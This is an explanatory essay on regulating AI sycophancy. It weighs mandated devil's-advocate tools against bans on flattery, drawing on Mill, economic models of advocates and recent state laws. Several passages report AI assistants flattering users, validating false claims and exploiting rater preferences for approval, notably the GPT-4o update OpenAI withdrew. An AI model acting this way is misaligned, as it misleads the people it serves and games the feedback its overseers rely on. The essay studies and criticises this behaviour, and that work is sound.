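# Should regulators ever prefer AI tools that disagree with their users?

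## What it means for an AI tool to disagree, and what a regulator can do about it

People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT about facts, work and private life, and they get much of their news from feeds assembled by recommender systems, software that selects and ranks the posts, videos, news or products a person sees. Both kinds of tool tend to give people more of what they already think or like. In an assistant, this tendency is called sycophancy. A model is sycophantic when it agrees with, validates or flatters the user and the facts or the situation do not warrant it. Whether a regulator should ever favour tools that disagree with their users depends first on what it means for a tool to disagree.

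Suppose a student tells an assistant that she has cut her sleep to four hours a night before an exam, and asks it to confirm that this is sensible. An agreeable assistant praises her discipline and tells her she knows her own limits. A neutral one explains that she will have more time to revise but remember less of what she revises, and leaves the decision to her. A challenging one asks how much she remembers of last night's reading and argues that the plan will lower her marks.

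Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built these three versions from one model, GPT-4o. In a three-week study, they had people discuss questionable decisions with them, such as neglecting sleep. A written instruction was enough to produce the sycophantic version. The neutral version needed a second pass to remove validating phrases from each draft, because the model tended to side with the user even without instructions. For the challenging version, the researchers inserted a hidden exchange in which the user appears to ask for flaws and contradictions. That assistant therefore looked for faults regardless of what the user had told it, which is different from concluding that she was wrong.

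### Three meanings of disagreement

A tool that disagrees on the merits contradicts the user only when its assessment of the evidence differs from hers. If the student plans to stop at ten and sleep eight hours, such a tool agrees with her.

Assigned opposition means that the tool argues against the user's view, whatever that view is. When told of the eight hours, it argues for working until three. A tool built to do this is called a devil's-advocate system, and it may argue against a person, a group or another AI's recommendation. Authentic dissent, by contrast, comes from someone who holds the opposing view. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) says that people who play devil's advocate can struggle to argue points they do not believe, and that their counterarguments come out superficial or less persuasive. Language models may have the same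 weakness, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuade better when the assigned side matches their prior stance.

Exposure diversity is the range of sources, topics or viewpoints that actually reaches a person, rather than the range available to her. A feed might show a student a video by a sleep researcher next to one praising all-nighters. If she already thinks sleep is important, the second video is counter-attitudinal content, meaning material that argues against her view. The feed does not indicate which video is right.

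| | When the user is right | When the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement on the merits | Agrees, if its assessment is sound | Contradicts her, if its assessment is sound |
| Assigned opposition | Argues against her | Argues against her |
| Exposure diversity | Shows her several views | Shows her several views |

A rule that favours one of these can work against another. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) grade each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then compare the grade with whether the user's claim was valid. They count validating a false claim, or challenging it too weakly, as inappropriate agreement, and strongly challenging a valid claim as inappropriate pushback. A tool legally required to oppose its users would produce inappropriate pushback whenever a user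 was right. A tool that answered every question with a balanced survey of opinion might satisfy a diversity rule but still fail the student who needed to hear that her plan was bad.

Counting how often a tool contradicts its users would not be enough to show whether it is sycophantic either. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. For example, when someone writes that he thinks he did something wrong, the model might assure him that he didn't, which contradicts his words but tells him what he hoped to hear.

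### Why assistants drift towards agreement

Companies first train a language model to predict text. They then adjust it using people's judgments of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each of that method's three steps can make the model more likely to agree with its users.

In the first step, rating, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 label 15,000 such pairs for 23 features and modelled which answer the raters chose. Matching the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted that an answer would be chosen, although raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about six percentage points. Experiments with users had similar results. Participants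 in the study by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, and those in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gave a heavily sycophantic assistant an average of 4.47 for respect, compared with 3.66 for an objective one.

In the second step, a separate program called the reward model learns to predict the ratings. It gives each answer a score r. In the usual version (the Bradley-Terry model), the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one 60% of the time, the agreeing answer scores about 0.41 points higher.

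The third step is optimisation, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses an idealised form in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where β measures how hard the company optimises. Suppose the untrained model agrees with a mistaken user half the time. Given the raters' 60–40 preference for agreement, the trained model agrees 60% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 5, so harder optimisation turns a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

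The same formula predicts the opposite effect if raters prefer answers that correct the user, so the direction has to be established by evidence. Shapira and colleagues took prompts that contained a user's false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they then drew many answers and kept the top-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

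Bhattacharjee and colleagues give reasons to doubt that raters' preferences explain all, or even most, of AI tools' tendency to agree with users. In three public collections of ratings, raters preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where the user was right. The results also depended heavily on who was rating. On mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured validation by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

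The Meta team also found two other sources of inappropriate agreement, which a regulator who looked only at the ratings would miss. The first is the written rubric. Companies increasingly use an AI model as the judge, and a rubric for a value that sounds harmless can reward deference. One AI-written rubric for "social harmony" favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. Training a small model on 20 such rubrics, which the team had picked for their likely effect, produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training on their opposites. The second source, a short profile of the user placed just before the question, had a bigger effect. It raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

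OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of the process going wrong in a finished product. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' positive response.

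OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday the 27th, the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter account, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

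This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and because it made several changes at once, nobody can tell how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The trial result is harder to dismiss. Users approved of the version that the company had to withdraw within days, so a firm that relies on its customers' approval to catch sycophancy may miss it.

### A similar pressure in feeds

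In feeds, clicks serve the same purpose as ratings. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes models that help select "content you're most likely to engage with". According to the marketing news site PPC Land, X's published code estimates the probability of 15 kinds of reaction to each post, including likes, reposts, blocks and reports, and combines these probabilities into a weighted score.

People do not always like what they engage with, however. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for 806 users with the latest posts from the accounts those users followed. The algorithm showed more anger, partisanship and hostility to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. When the researchers re-ranked the posts by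 what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but the feed may have tilted towards the user's own side. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found by contrast that feeds participants curated themselves had about as much content from across the political divide as the engagement-driven feed. An engagement-ranked feed is therefore a poor analogy for a flattering assistant, and a remedy for one may not work for the other.

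### What a verdict is worth

Suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions and gets 70% of them right. A tool gets 80% right, and its errors have nothing to do with hers. Out of 100 questions:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 56 | 14 |
| User wrong | 24 | 6 |

The user and the tool disagree on 38 of the 100 questions, and the tool is right on 24 of those, or 63%. They agree on the other 62 and are right on 90% of them. The user's chance of being right rises from 70% to 90% when the tool agrees with her and falls to 37% when it disagrees. If she switches her answer whenever the tool disagrees, she gets 80 right.

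A tool that always agrees with the user gives her no information, because it agrees whether she is right or wrong. Her chance of being right stays at 70%. A tool that always disagrees is equally uninformative, because it rejects all 100 of her answers. A user who knows how either tool behaves can ignore it. But a user who mistakes constant agreement for an independent opinion feels 90% sure and is right 70% of the time, and one who trusts constant disagreement and switches her answers gets 30 right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes both mistakes more likely.

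Most assistants fall somewhere in between. If the tool echoes the user on half the questions and judges the rest independently, it contradicts her only 19 times in 100, though it is still right in 63% of those cases. Its agreement becomes less informative, because she is now right 78% of the time when it agrees, down from 90%. Half is a plausible rate. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, take 50 to 70% from earlier measurements as a rough estimate of how often leading models respond sycophantically. Some users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) complained that once ChatGPT would validate any position, its feedback meant nothing.

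Shared errors also make agreement a weaker signal, and a model that learned from human writing will share some human misconceptions. If the user and the tool are both wrong on 12 questions instead of 6, with the same overall scores, the answers they agree on are right 84% of the time.

A tool assigned to disagree, then, can help only by giving reasons the user had not considered. How much those reasons help depends on how the tool picks them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, an AI offered another sequence that obeyed the rule. When the AI chose sequences to fit the person's guess, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 14.1% when it chose sequences to contradict the guess, a difference small enough to be chance. The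 success rate was 29.5% when the sequences came from a random list, regardless of the guess, and 5.9% with an unmodified GPT model. Number puzzles are very different from decisions about sleep or friendship, but the ranking fits the arithmetic, since people learned the most from evidence that did not depend on their opinion.

Making sure that every argument is true is not enough either. Chandra and colleagues simulated perfectly rational users talking to a chatbot that reported only true facts but chose whichever one best supported the user's latest opinion. Some users still became 99% certain of something false, though fewer than with a chatbot that could also invent facts. A devil's advocate who presents only the facts on the other side is also being selective, and can mislead a user in the opposite direction if the user assumes those are all the facts.

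### The regulator's instruments

A regulator that wants more of any of these kinds of disagreement can use disclosure, an option, a default, public procurement, a ban or a mandate, listed here from least to most forceful.

Disclosure rules require a company to publish information without requiring it to change its product. The information could cover test results, such as how often the model endorses a false claim, or the company's incentives. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of questions for companies, which former US consumer-protection officials helped write, asks whether a firm has compared how sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions affect growth and subscriptions, and whether executives' pay depends on how many messages users send.

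A regulator can require a company to offer an alternative as an option, such as an assistant that challenges the user or a feed without engagement ranking. Facebook already has such a feed, which lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first. An option changes nothing for people who do not choose it, and many may not. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three assistants without labels, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to continue with. A regulator can instead require a default, so that the product starts in the setting the regulator prefers and the user can switch it off. A default reaches everyone who never opens the settings, but it also has to suit them. OpenAI remarked after the GPT-4o episode that with 500 million weekly users, no single default can capture every preference.

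A government can use its procurement rules to buy only assistants that pass, for example, a test for inappropriate agreement. This binds only the firms that want the contract, and the products other customers use stay the same unless those firms find it cheaper to sell one version to everyone.

A ban forbids a particular design, such as training a model to maximise users' approval, and allows every other design. Its effect depends largely on which products it covers. The usual legal term is "companion chatbot", meaning a conversational AI that can sustain a relationship with a user, and some statutes define it broadly enough to include general assistants. A mandate generally goes further by requiring the tool to do something, such as correct false claims, argue the other side, or reserve part of a feed for content that challenges the user's views. But a narrow mandate can burden a company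 less than a sweeping ban.

Public health has a well-known ranking of this sort, the "intervention ladder" set out by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in *Nuffield Council response to consultation on mandating calorie labelling*. It places changing a default below financial incentives, and financial incentives below restricting choice. Such ladders reflect a worry about paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices for her own good without her consent. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that the Nuffield version treats every intervention as reducing autonomy, when some increase it. The objection has some force here, because the ranking above measures how tightly a rule binds the company, not how much it limits the user's freedom. A ban on unrequested flattery takes little freedom from the student and may leave her better informed about her own plan, while a default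 that makes her defend every request takes more, although it ranks two rungs lower.

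## The case for requiring tools to argue against their users

Defenders of requiring AI tools to argue the other side want users to meet the arguments against their views, even when those views are right. For that purpose, it doesn't matter that a tool that always objects gives users no clue as to whether they are wrong.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for exposing people to disagreement in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), which defends the free discussion of unpopular opinions. Such an opinion may be true or partly true, and people who silence it lose a chance to correct themselves. Mill thought they lose something even if it is false. A person who has never had to defend a true belief holds it as a prejudice, and over time may forget what it means, so that it becomes a "dead dogma, not a living truth". If she cannot answer the objections, or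 does not know what they are, she has no grounds for preferring her opinion to its opposite. For example, a student may sleep eight hours before an exam only because everyone recommends it. She is right to do so, but she has no answer for a classmate who recommends studying all night.

Mill saw that real opponents become scarcer as knowledge grows and people come to agree. He wanted teachers to find a substitute that would press the difficulties of a question on learners as hard as an opponent eager to convert them. Socrates' dialogues and the disputations of medieval universities had done this. Where an important truth has no opponents, he wrote, people must imagine them and give them the best case "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". Even the Catholic Church, in his view the most intolerant of churches, heard everything the devil could say against a person before declaring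 them a saint.

Nobody in 1859 could have given every reader a skilled opponent. A language model can argue almost any side of almost any question in seconds, so the substitute Mill wanted is now easy to provide. It may also be more necessary, if people ask an agreeable assistant about questions on which a friend or colleague would have argued with them.

Mill's text only partly supports such a requirement. He wanted people to hear objections from "persons who actually believe them", and a model instructed to object does not supply that kind of dissent. He also exempted mathematics, where he thought all the argument is on one side, so a tool that had to oppose every statement would have to invent objections to mathematical truths. His advice was for teachers, and the chapter opens by denying that a government may decide which arguments people are allowed to hear. A rule that adds arguments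 is not censorship, but someone would still have to choose them, and Mill's separate case against paternalism weighs against pressing them on an adult who has not asked.

### What the designers propose

*AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) proposes something close to Mill's substitute. Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, begins with a history professor who asked the Bing chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy. The chatbot reported a "general consensus" that he was complex and contradictory. A historian would ask who constructed that account, from what sources, and what other accounts exist. A reader without that training might not, and better fact-checking would not help, because the answer contains no plain error. Sarkar wants AI to act as a "provocateur" that questions the user's report instead of writing it, asking where the arguments are weak, what the report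 assumes and whether it is worth writing at all.

*When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024), which describes a prototype of such a tool, argues that people who use AI at work may stop thinking critically and defer to its output, and that this is a greater risk than factual errors. If so, more accurate assistants could make the problem worse by making deference more comfortable. This is the best reason to prefer tools assigned to oppose their users over tools that disagree only on the merits. A tool that objects only when the user is wrong doesn't make her exercise her judgment the rest of the time, so more skilled users get less practice.

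Most of Sarkar's evidence comes from education. In one line of research, software that periodically asked students questions, such as what image they had formed from a text, produced lasting gains in reading comprehension. He warns that such results may not carry over to professional work, and that "a constant barrage of criticism would frustrate users". Designers do not yet know what kind of challenge to offer or how often, and they lack benchmark tasks for evaluating tools that challenge users. A regulator would need that knowledge and those benchmarks before writing a standard. Sarkar addresses his proposal to software developers and does not ask for regulation.

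Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) go further in *Antagonistic AI* and consider systems that are critical, rude, interrupting or dismissive. They distinguish opposing a user's ideas from competing against her, as a game opponent does, and from attacking her character or appearance. They list seven possible benefits, including resilience, catharsis, self-reflection and stronger ideas. The support for these is thin. It comes from a review of how people use antagonism elsewhere, the researchers' own experiments with prompts, and a two-hour workshop in which 17 volunteers, most with a computing background, imagined products. One of the three researchers found a prompt called "Debbie Downer", which harshly criticises every idea, useful enough to keep using at work. Another received a reply from the model Llama 2 that called quitting smoking a stupid idea.

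They also gave a draft of their paper to GPT-4 and asked it to be as antagonistic as possible. Its critique was that they had taken the ethics too lightly and had little empirical evidence of benefits. They were defensive at first, but then revised the paper. This is a fair example of how well assigned opposition can work when users have asked for it.

Cai and colleagues suggest that antagonistic AI benefits users because they control the antagonism, and that this control may be essential. They compare it to psychodrama, where patients agree to have painful situations acted out. They therefore want users to opt in after a full briefing, to have an emergency stop, and to receive only the kind of antagonism they agreed to. They want the law to protect children and other vulnerable users and leave adults free to choose. Requiring tools to argue with their users would remove the control on which,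 in their account, the benefits depend.

### Why organisations pay people to take sides

Economists also value opposition because it can get people to look for evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an organisation might hire two partisans instead of one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends their model.

Suppose a transport ministry can raise a speed limit, lower it or leave it alone. There may be good evidence for raising it, for lowering it, for both or for neither. The ministry changes the limit if it receives evidence for one side only, and leaves it alone if it receives evidence for both or neither. Searching for evidence on one side takes an investigator €100 worth of effort and succeeds 30% of the time. The ministry cannot verify how hard anyone searched or base a contract on the quality of the evidence,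 so it can tie pay only to the decision.

A neutral investigator earns a reward whenever the limit changes. If she searches for evidence on one side, her chance of the reward is 30%. If she searches both sides, it is 42%, the chance that exactly one search succeeds. The second search adds only 12 points because it sometimes turns up evidence that cancels what she has already found. The ministry has to offer €833 to make those 12 points worth another €100 of effort. Rewarding her for an unchanged limit would not help, since she could earn that reward by doing nothing.

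Now suppose the ministry hires two advocates and pays one only if the limit goes up and the other only if it goes down. Each wins when her own search succeeds and her opponent's fails, which happens 21% of the time. Neither has to look for evidence that would cost her the payment.

| | One neutral investigator | Two opposed advocates |
|---|---|---|
| What the extra search adds to the searcher's chance of a reward | 12 points | 21 points |
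| Reward needed to make it worthwhile | €833 | €476 |
| Average total pay for two searches | €350 | €200 |

If a search costs K and succeeds with probability x, the neutral investigator needs a reward of K/[x(1 − 2x)] to search both sides, and each advocate needs K/[x(1 − x)] to search one. Once x reaches one half, a second search no longer improves the neutral investigator's chance of a reward, so no reward of this kind will get her to make it, while the two advocates still search both sides between them.

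The saving depends on when the evidence arrives. Beniers and colleagues consider evidence that arrives in two stages. An advocate who learns halfway through that her opponent has succeeded can only hope to keep the limit where it is, so the ministry has to reward that outcome too, which raises its costs. It can avoid this by having the advocates search one after the other and setting the second one's pay based on what the first found, though the decision then takes longer. Many European governments draw up budgets this way, with spending ministries arguing for more money before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

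### An adviser who starts from a different belief

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies a single adviser who wants the same thing as the person he advises but starts with a different opinion. Suppose a manager expects a project to take 10 weeks and her adviser expects 14. Both want the schedule to be as accurate as possible, and each one's loss grows with the square of the error. Looking for evidence takes effort that the adviser would rather avoid, but the harder he works, the more likely he is to find some. He can hide what he finds but cannot falsify it. Suppose also that the evidence is as reliable as each person's starting belief, so each of them moves halfway towards it.

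The adviser expects the evidence to point to about 14 weeks, which would move the manager from 10 weeks to 12. He thinks she is wrong, so he sees this as a gain and works harder to find the evidence. Che and Kartik call this the persuasion motive. An adviser who also started at 10 weeks would still value better information, but he would not expect it to move her in any particular direction.

Suppose, though, that he finds evidence pointing to 6 weeks. His own estimate is now 10, halfway between 14 and 6. The manager will plan for 8 weeks if he reports the evidence and 10 if he doesn't, so he says nothing, and she loses information that a like-minded adviser would have passed on.

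A sensible manager knows that the adviser might hide evidence of a shorter project. When he comes back with nothing, she suspects that he has done so and plans for somewhat less than 10 weeks. Che and Kartik call this a prejudicial effect. It gives the adviser a second reason to work, because he can avoid her suspicion only by bringing hard evidence.

The manager does best with an adviser who disagrees with her at least a little. An adviser who disagrees only slightly hides almost nothing, but he already has a real motive to persuade her. This benefit comes from different beliefs about the facts. An adviser who shares her beliefs but prefers a different decision has no reason to expect the evidence to help him, and a small difference of that kind may not benefit her. Che and Kartik also find that the manager should make the decision herself, because an adviser with the power to decide would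 not need to persuade anyone.

All of this depends on the adviser choosing how hard to work. Che and Kartik find that if his effort is fixed, the manager has no reason to want an adviser who disagrees, and she is strictly better off with one who agrees unless the evidence settles the matter completely.

### When the adviser is software

A deployed language model is not paid for winning an argument and does not bear the expense of a longer search. How thoroughly it searches depends on its training, its instructions and how much computing somebody pays for. This is close to the fixed-effort case, in which disagreement brings no benefit and selective reporting still does harm. The case for hiring advocates is also weaker. The neutral investigator avoided the second search because it could lose her the reward, but a model has no money at stake when findings conflict, so a company can instruct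 one model to search for evidence on both sides.

If a company trains a model by rewarding it for users' approval, evidence against a user's opinion may lower the model's score, much as conflicting evidence lowered the investigator's pay. A second tool, trained to find evidence for the other side, might correct for this. But the company could instead stop rewarding approval, which would address the cause without requiring a second tool.

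One argument for advocates still applies when the advocates are software, because it does not depend on effort. Beniers and colleagues describe a result by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts about people who believe advice without allowing for the adviser's motives. Such people are better off hearing from several advisers with conflicting interests, since one is likely to reveal what another conceals. Many users of AI assistants probably take advice this way. However, the result requires advocates on both sides, and a user with a single AI tool arguing against them has to act as both the other advocate and the judge.

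The economic argument may also apply to the people who work with the tool. A loan officer who knows that the credit committee will see the tool's objections alongside her recommendation has a reason to gather better evidence beforehand. Like Che and Kartik's adviser, she faces an audience that will not take her word for it. The tool's lack of motives hardly matters, because she is the one gathering the evidence.

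*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) models a tool with no incentives. The tool offers a person a few options, and she chooses among them imperfectly. Its ranking of the options may differ from hers. Differences over options she considers worthless always help her, because a good option is easier to pick out beside a bad one. Differences over the options she values most always harm her. A rule that simply required tools to depart from their users' preferences would produce both helpful and harmful differences.

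### Existing rules on organised dissent

Governments already require some organisations to arrange for dissent. Three years after the September 11 attacks, the US Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Section 1017, which is still in force, requires the Director of National Intelligence to set up a process for "alternative analysis", also known as red-team analysis. The Director must also make a named person or body responsible for ensuring that intelligence agencies carry out this analysis on the information and conclusions in their reports.

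The duty applies only "as appropriate", so an agency need not challenge every report. In the sections that follow, Congress backed up the duty by making dissent an institutional responsibility and assigning it to people outside the original team. Section 1019 requires regular reviews of finished reports by someone who took no direct part in producing them. The reviewer should check, among other things, whether the reports include alternative analyses where appropriate. Section 1020 gives analysts in the Director's office someone to go to with complaints of bias or political pressure.

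US bank regulators have a similar idea, which they call "effective challenge", for the statistical models that banks use for tasks such as estimating losses. It means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have the standing in the organisation to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 and kept the idea.

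The guidance is a weaker precedent for regulating AI assistants than it sounds. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it sets no enforceable standards. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that failing to follow it will not on its own bring supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. According to the OCC, the regulator of national banks, the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. Moreover, a mandate for disagreeable AI would reverse the roles in effective challenge, in which people question a model.

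The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with people who trust a machine too much. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, that person must be able to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the system's output. A provider might meet this duty with a tool that argues against its own recommendations, but Article 14 does not require one, and a warning and some training might be enough.

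The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed it. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

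### Limiting the mandate to professional decisions

These precedents all concern people whose decisions at work affect others. They suggest a narrower mandate, under which tools would have to challenge users on consequential professional decisions but not in private conversation. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan, much of the harm falls on the applicant, who chose neither the tool nor the officer who relied on it. Requiring the officer to hear objections protects the applicant, which largely answers the charge of paternalism. That charge is much stronger against a rule that makes an assistant argue with someone about his own marriage.

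Professional settings also make it easier to say what a good objection is. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026), a workshop paper based on its researchers' experience with two systems, argues that challenges must be specific to a field to support critical thinking. Sarkar notes that history, nursing and psychology have formal accounts of critical thinking and teach it, while no such standard exists for building a spreadsheet or drafting a company announcement. A regulator could borrow a standard from fields like nursing but would have to invent one for tasks like building spreadsheets.

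If an AI system recommended refusing a loan, a narrow rule would require the officer to record her own view first. If she agreed with the refusal, a second system would present the best evidence for lending, labeled as having been assigned that side. She would answer its main points in the loan file and then decide. Because she would record her view first, the objections would respond to her own conclusion. Leaving the decision to her fits Che and Kartik's finding about authority.

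To counter automation bias, the second system should argue against the first system's recommendation when the officer has accepted it. If it argued against whatever she concluded, then when she had rightly overruled the first system, it would push her back towards that system's mistake.

The duty would have to depend on how the tool is used. The officer might consult the same general assistant about a loan in the morning and about her marriage in the evening. A rule for the model's developer would be hard to limit to the first use, but a rule for the bank would cover only her work. It could also limit the tool's objections to the decision, leaving out criticism of the officer herself. In Cai and colleagues' workshop, an imaginary product called "Tough Love" gave brutally honest feedback at work, which led the researchers to ask when such feedback would worsen bias and imbalances of power.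 An employee cannot easily opt out of a tool her employer requires, so she has a stronger claim than a private user to protection from personal criticism.

This version gives up much of what Mill wanted. He cared about how people hold their beliefs on morals, religion and politics, which most people discuss in private. *It makes you think* (2025) argues that tools for work should aim to improve the user's own thinking and lasting skill, even if the finished product is good and critical thinking happened somewhere in the process. A loan applicant has less reason to care who did the thinking. She needs a sound decision, and experiments on devil's advocates, rather than Mill's argument, can test whether assigned objections make decisions sounder.

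Even the narrow rule could become a formality. Software can attach a page of weak objections to every file far more cheaply than a human critic could, and staff would soon learn to click past them. Congress's phrase "as appropriate" suggests limiting the challenge to cases where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. The banking agencies' definition of effective challenge suggests a second safeguard, a person who reads the objections and the officer's replies and can send the file back. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for an independent expert because it is likely to share the first one's errors, and no software has the standing to get a decision changed.

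## The case for banning flattery without requiring opposition

A regulator could forbid agreement that the facts do not support and leave the rest of a tool's behaviour alone. Under this rule, an assistant would be barred from telling a student preparing for an exam that sleeping four hours a night is a good plan. If she said she was sleeping eight hours, it could agree with her without having to invent an argument for sleeping less.

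Banning flattery makes a tool's agreement more informative, because the tool can agree with its user only when its own assessment supports her. If the tool always had to oppose her, she would learn nothing from its verdict.

The rule also spares the regulator from choosing which objections people should hear, a difficulty for anyone who wants to turn Mill's advice to teachers into law. Its supporters answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that a company whose assistant praises a bad plan to please the user is misleading a customer, and few people object when consumer law forbids that. This argument is weaker when someone wants comfort after a bad day and knows that is what she is getting.

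### Who wants flattery restricted

US state attorneys general (2025), who enforce their states' consumer laws, set out a version of this position in a letter of 9 December to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and other AI companies. The coalition had 42 members (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The attorneys general describe a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for instance by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate its answers instead of improving the answers. The rest of their definition closely follows OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update.

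The letter quotes a chatbot that reassured a user, "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'". The attorneys general call sycophantic outputs dark patterns, or designs that subvert people's autonomy. They write that these outputs have harmed people "without prior vulnerabilities" as well as children, the elderly and people with mental illness. They suspect that the companies are already breaking laws on defective products, missing warnings and unfair or deceptive practices.

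They made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. The demands include that companies test for sycophancy before release and publish the results, train the people who rate answers, keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions, and recall a model if they cannot stop its dangerous outputs. None would require a chatbot to argue with its users. But the letter is an accusation, and it relies heavily on press reports and lawsuits in which it is hard to separate the effect of flattery from everything else that went wrong.

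Some researchers who measure sycophancy also want it regulated. Dan Jurafsky, who co-wrote Cheng and colleagues' study of social sycophancy, told Stanford University (2026) that sycophancy is "a safety issue" and that "stricter standards" should keep "morally unsafe models from proliferating". In the published version of the study, 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal conduct. The team has found ways to reduce the tendency, and even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. Companies might therefore be able to comply with little effort, but a model that is more critical of everyone will also criticise more good plans, so a company would still have to check that it had not replaced flattery with assigned opposition.

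Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, wants lawmakers to treat sycophantic behaviour that reinforces harmful beliefs "as safety failures rather than acceptable engagement tactics". *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) draws on more than a year of research with chatbot users, therapists and developers. Most of the users knew they were talking to a machine and still took comfort from it. Oduro concludes that the notices many states require, telling people that a chatbot is not human, will do little to protect them. She recommends limits on chatbot design for users of every age, backed by independent audits and state attorneys general.

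These supporters do not quite agree on what is wrong with flattery. The attorneys general object to chatbots seeking the user's approval, while Oduro objects to them reinforcing beliefs that could hurt someone. A chatbot that confirms a wrong answer in a pub quiz to please the user does what the attorneys general describe, but hardly what worries Oduro. Legislators who want to ban flattery have to choose between these definitions or find another one.

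### Three American laws

In 2026 at least four US states passed laws that restrict flattery or praise by chatbots, all to protect users under 18. New York, California and Connecticut each worded theirs differently. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe AI companion features", one of which is to "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October.

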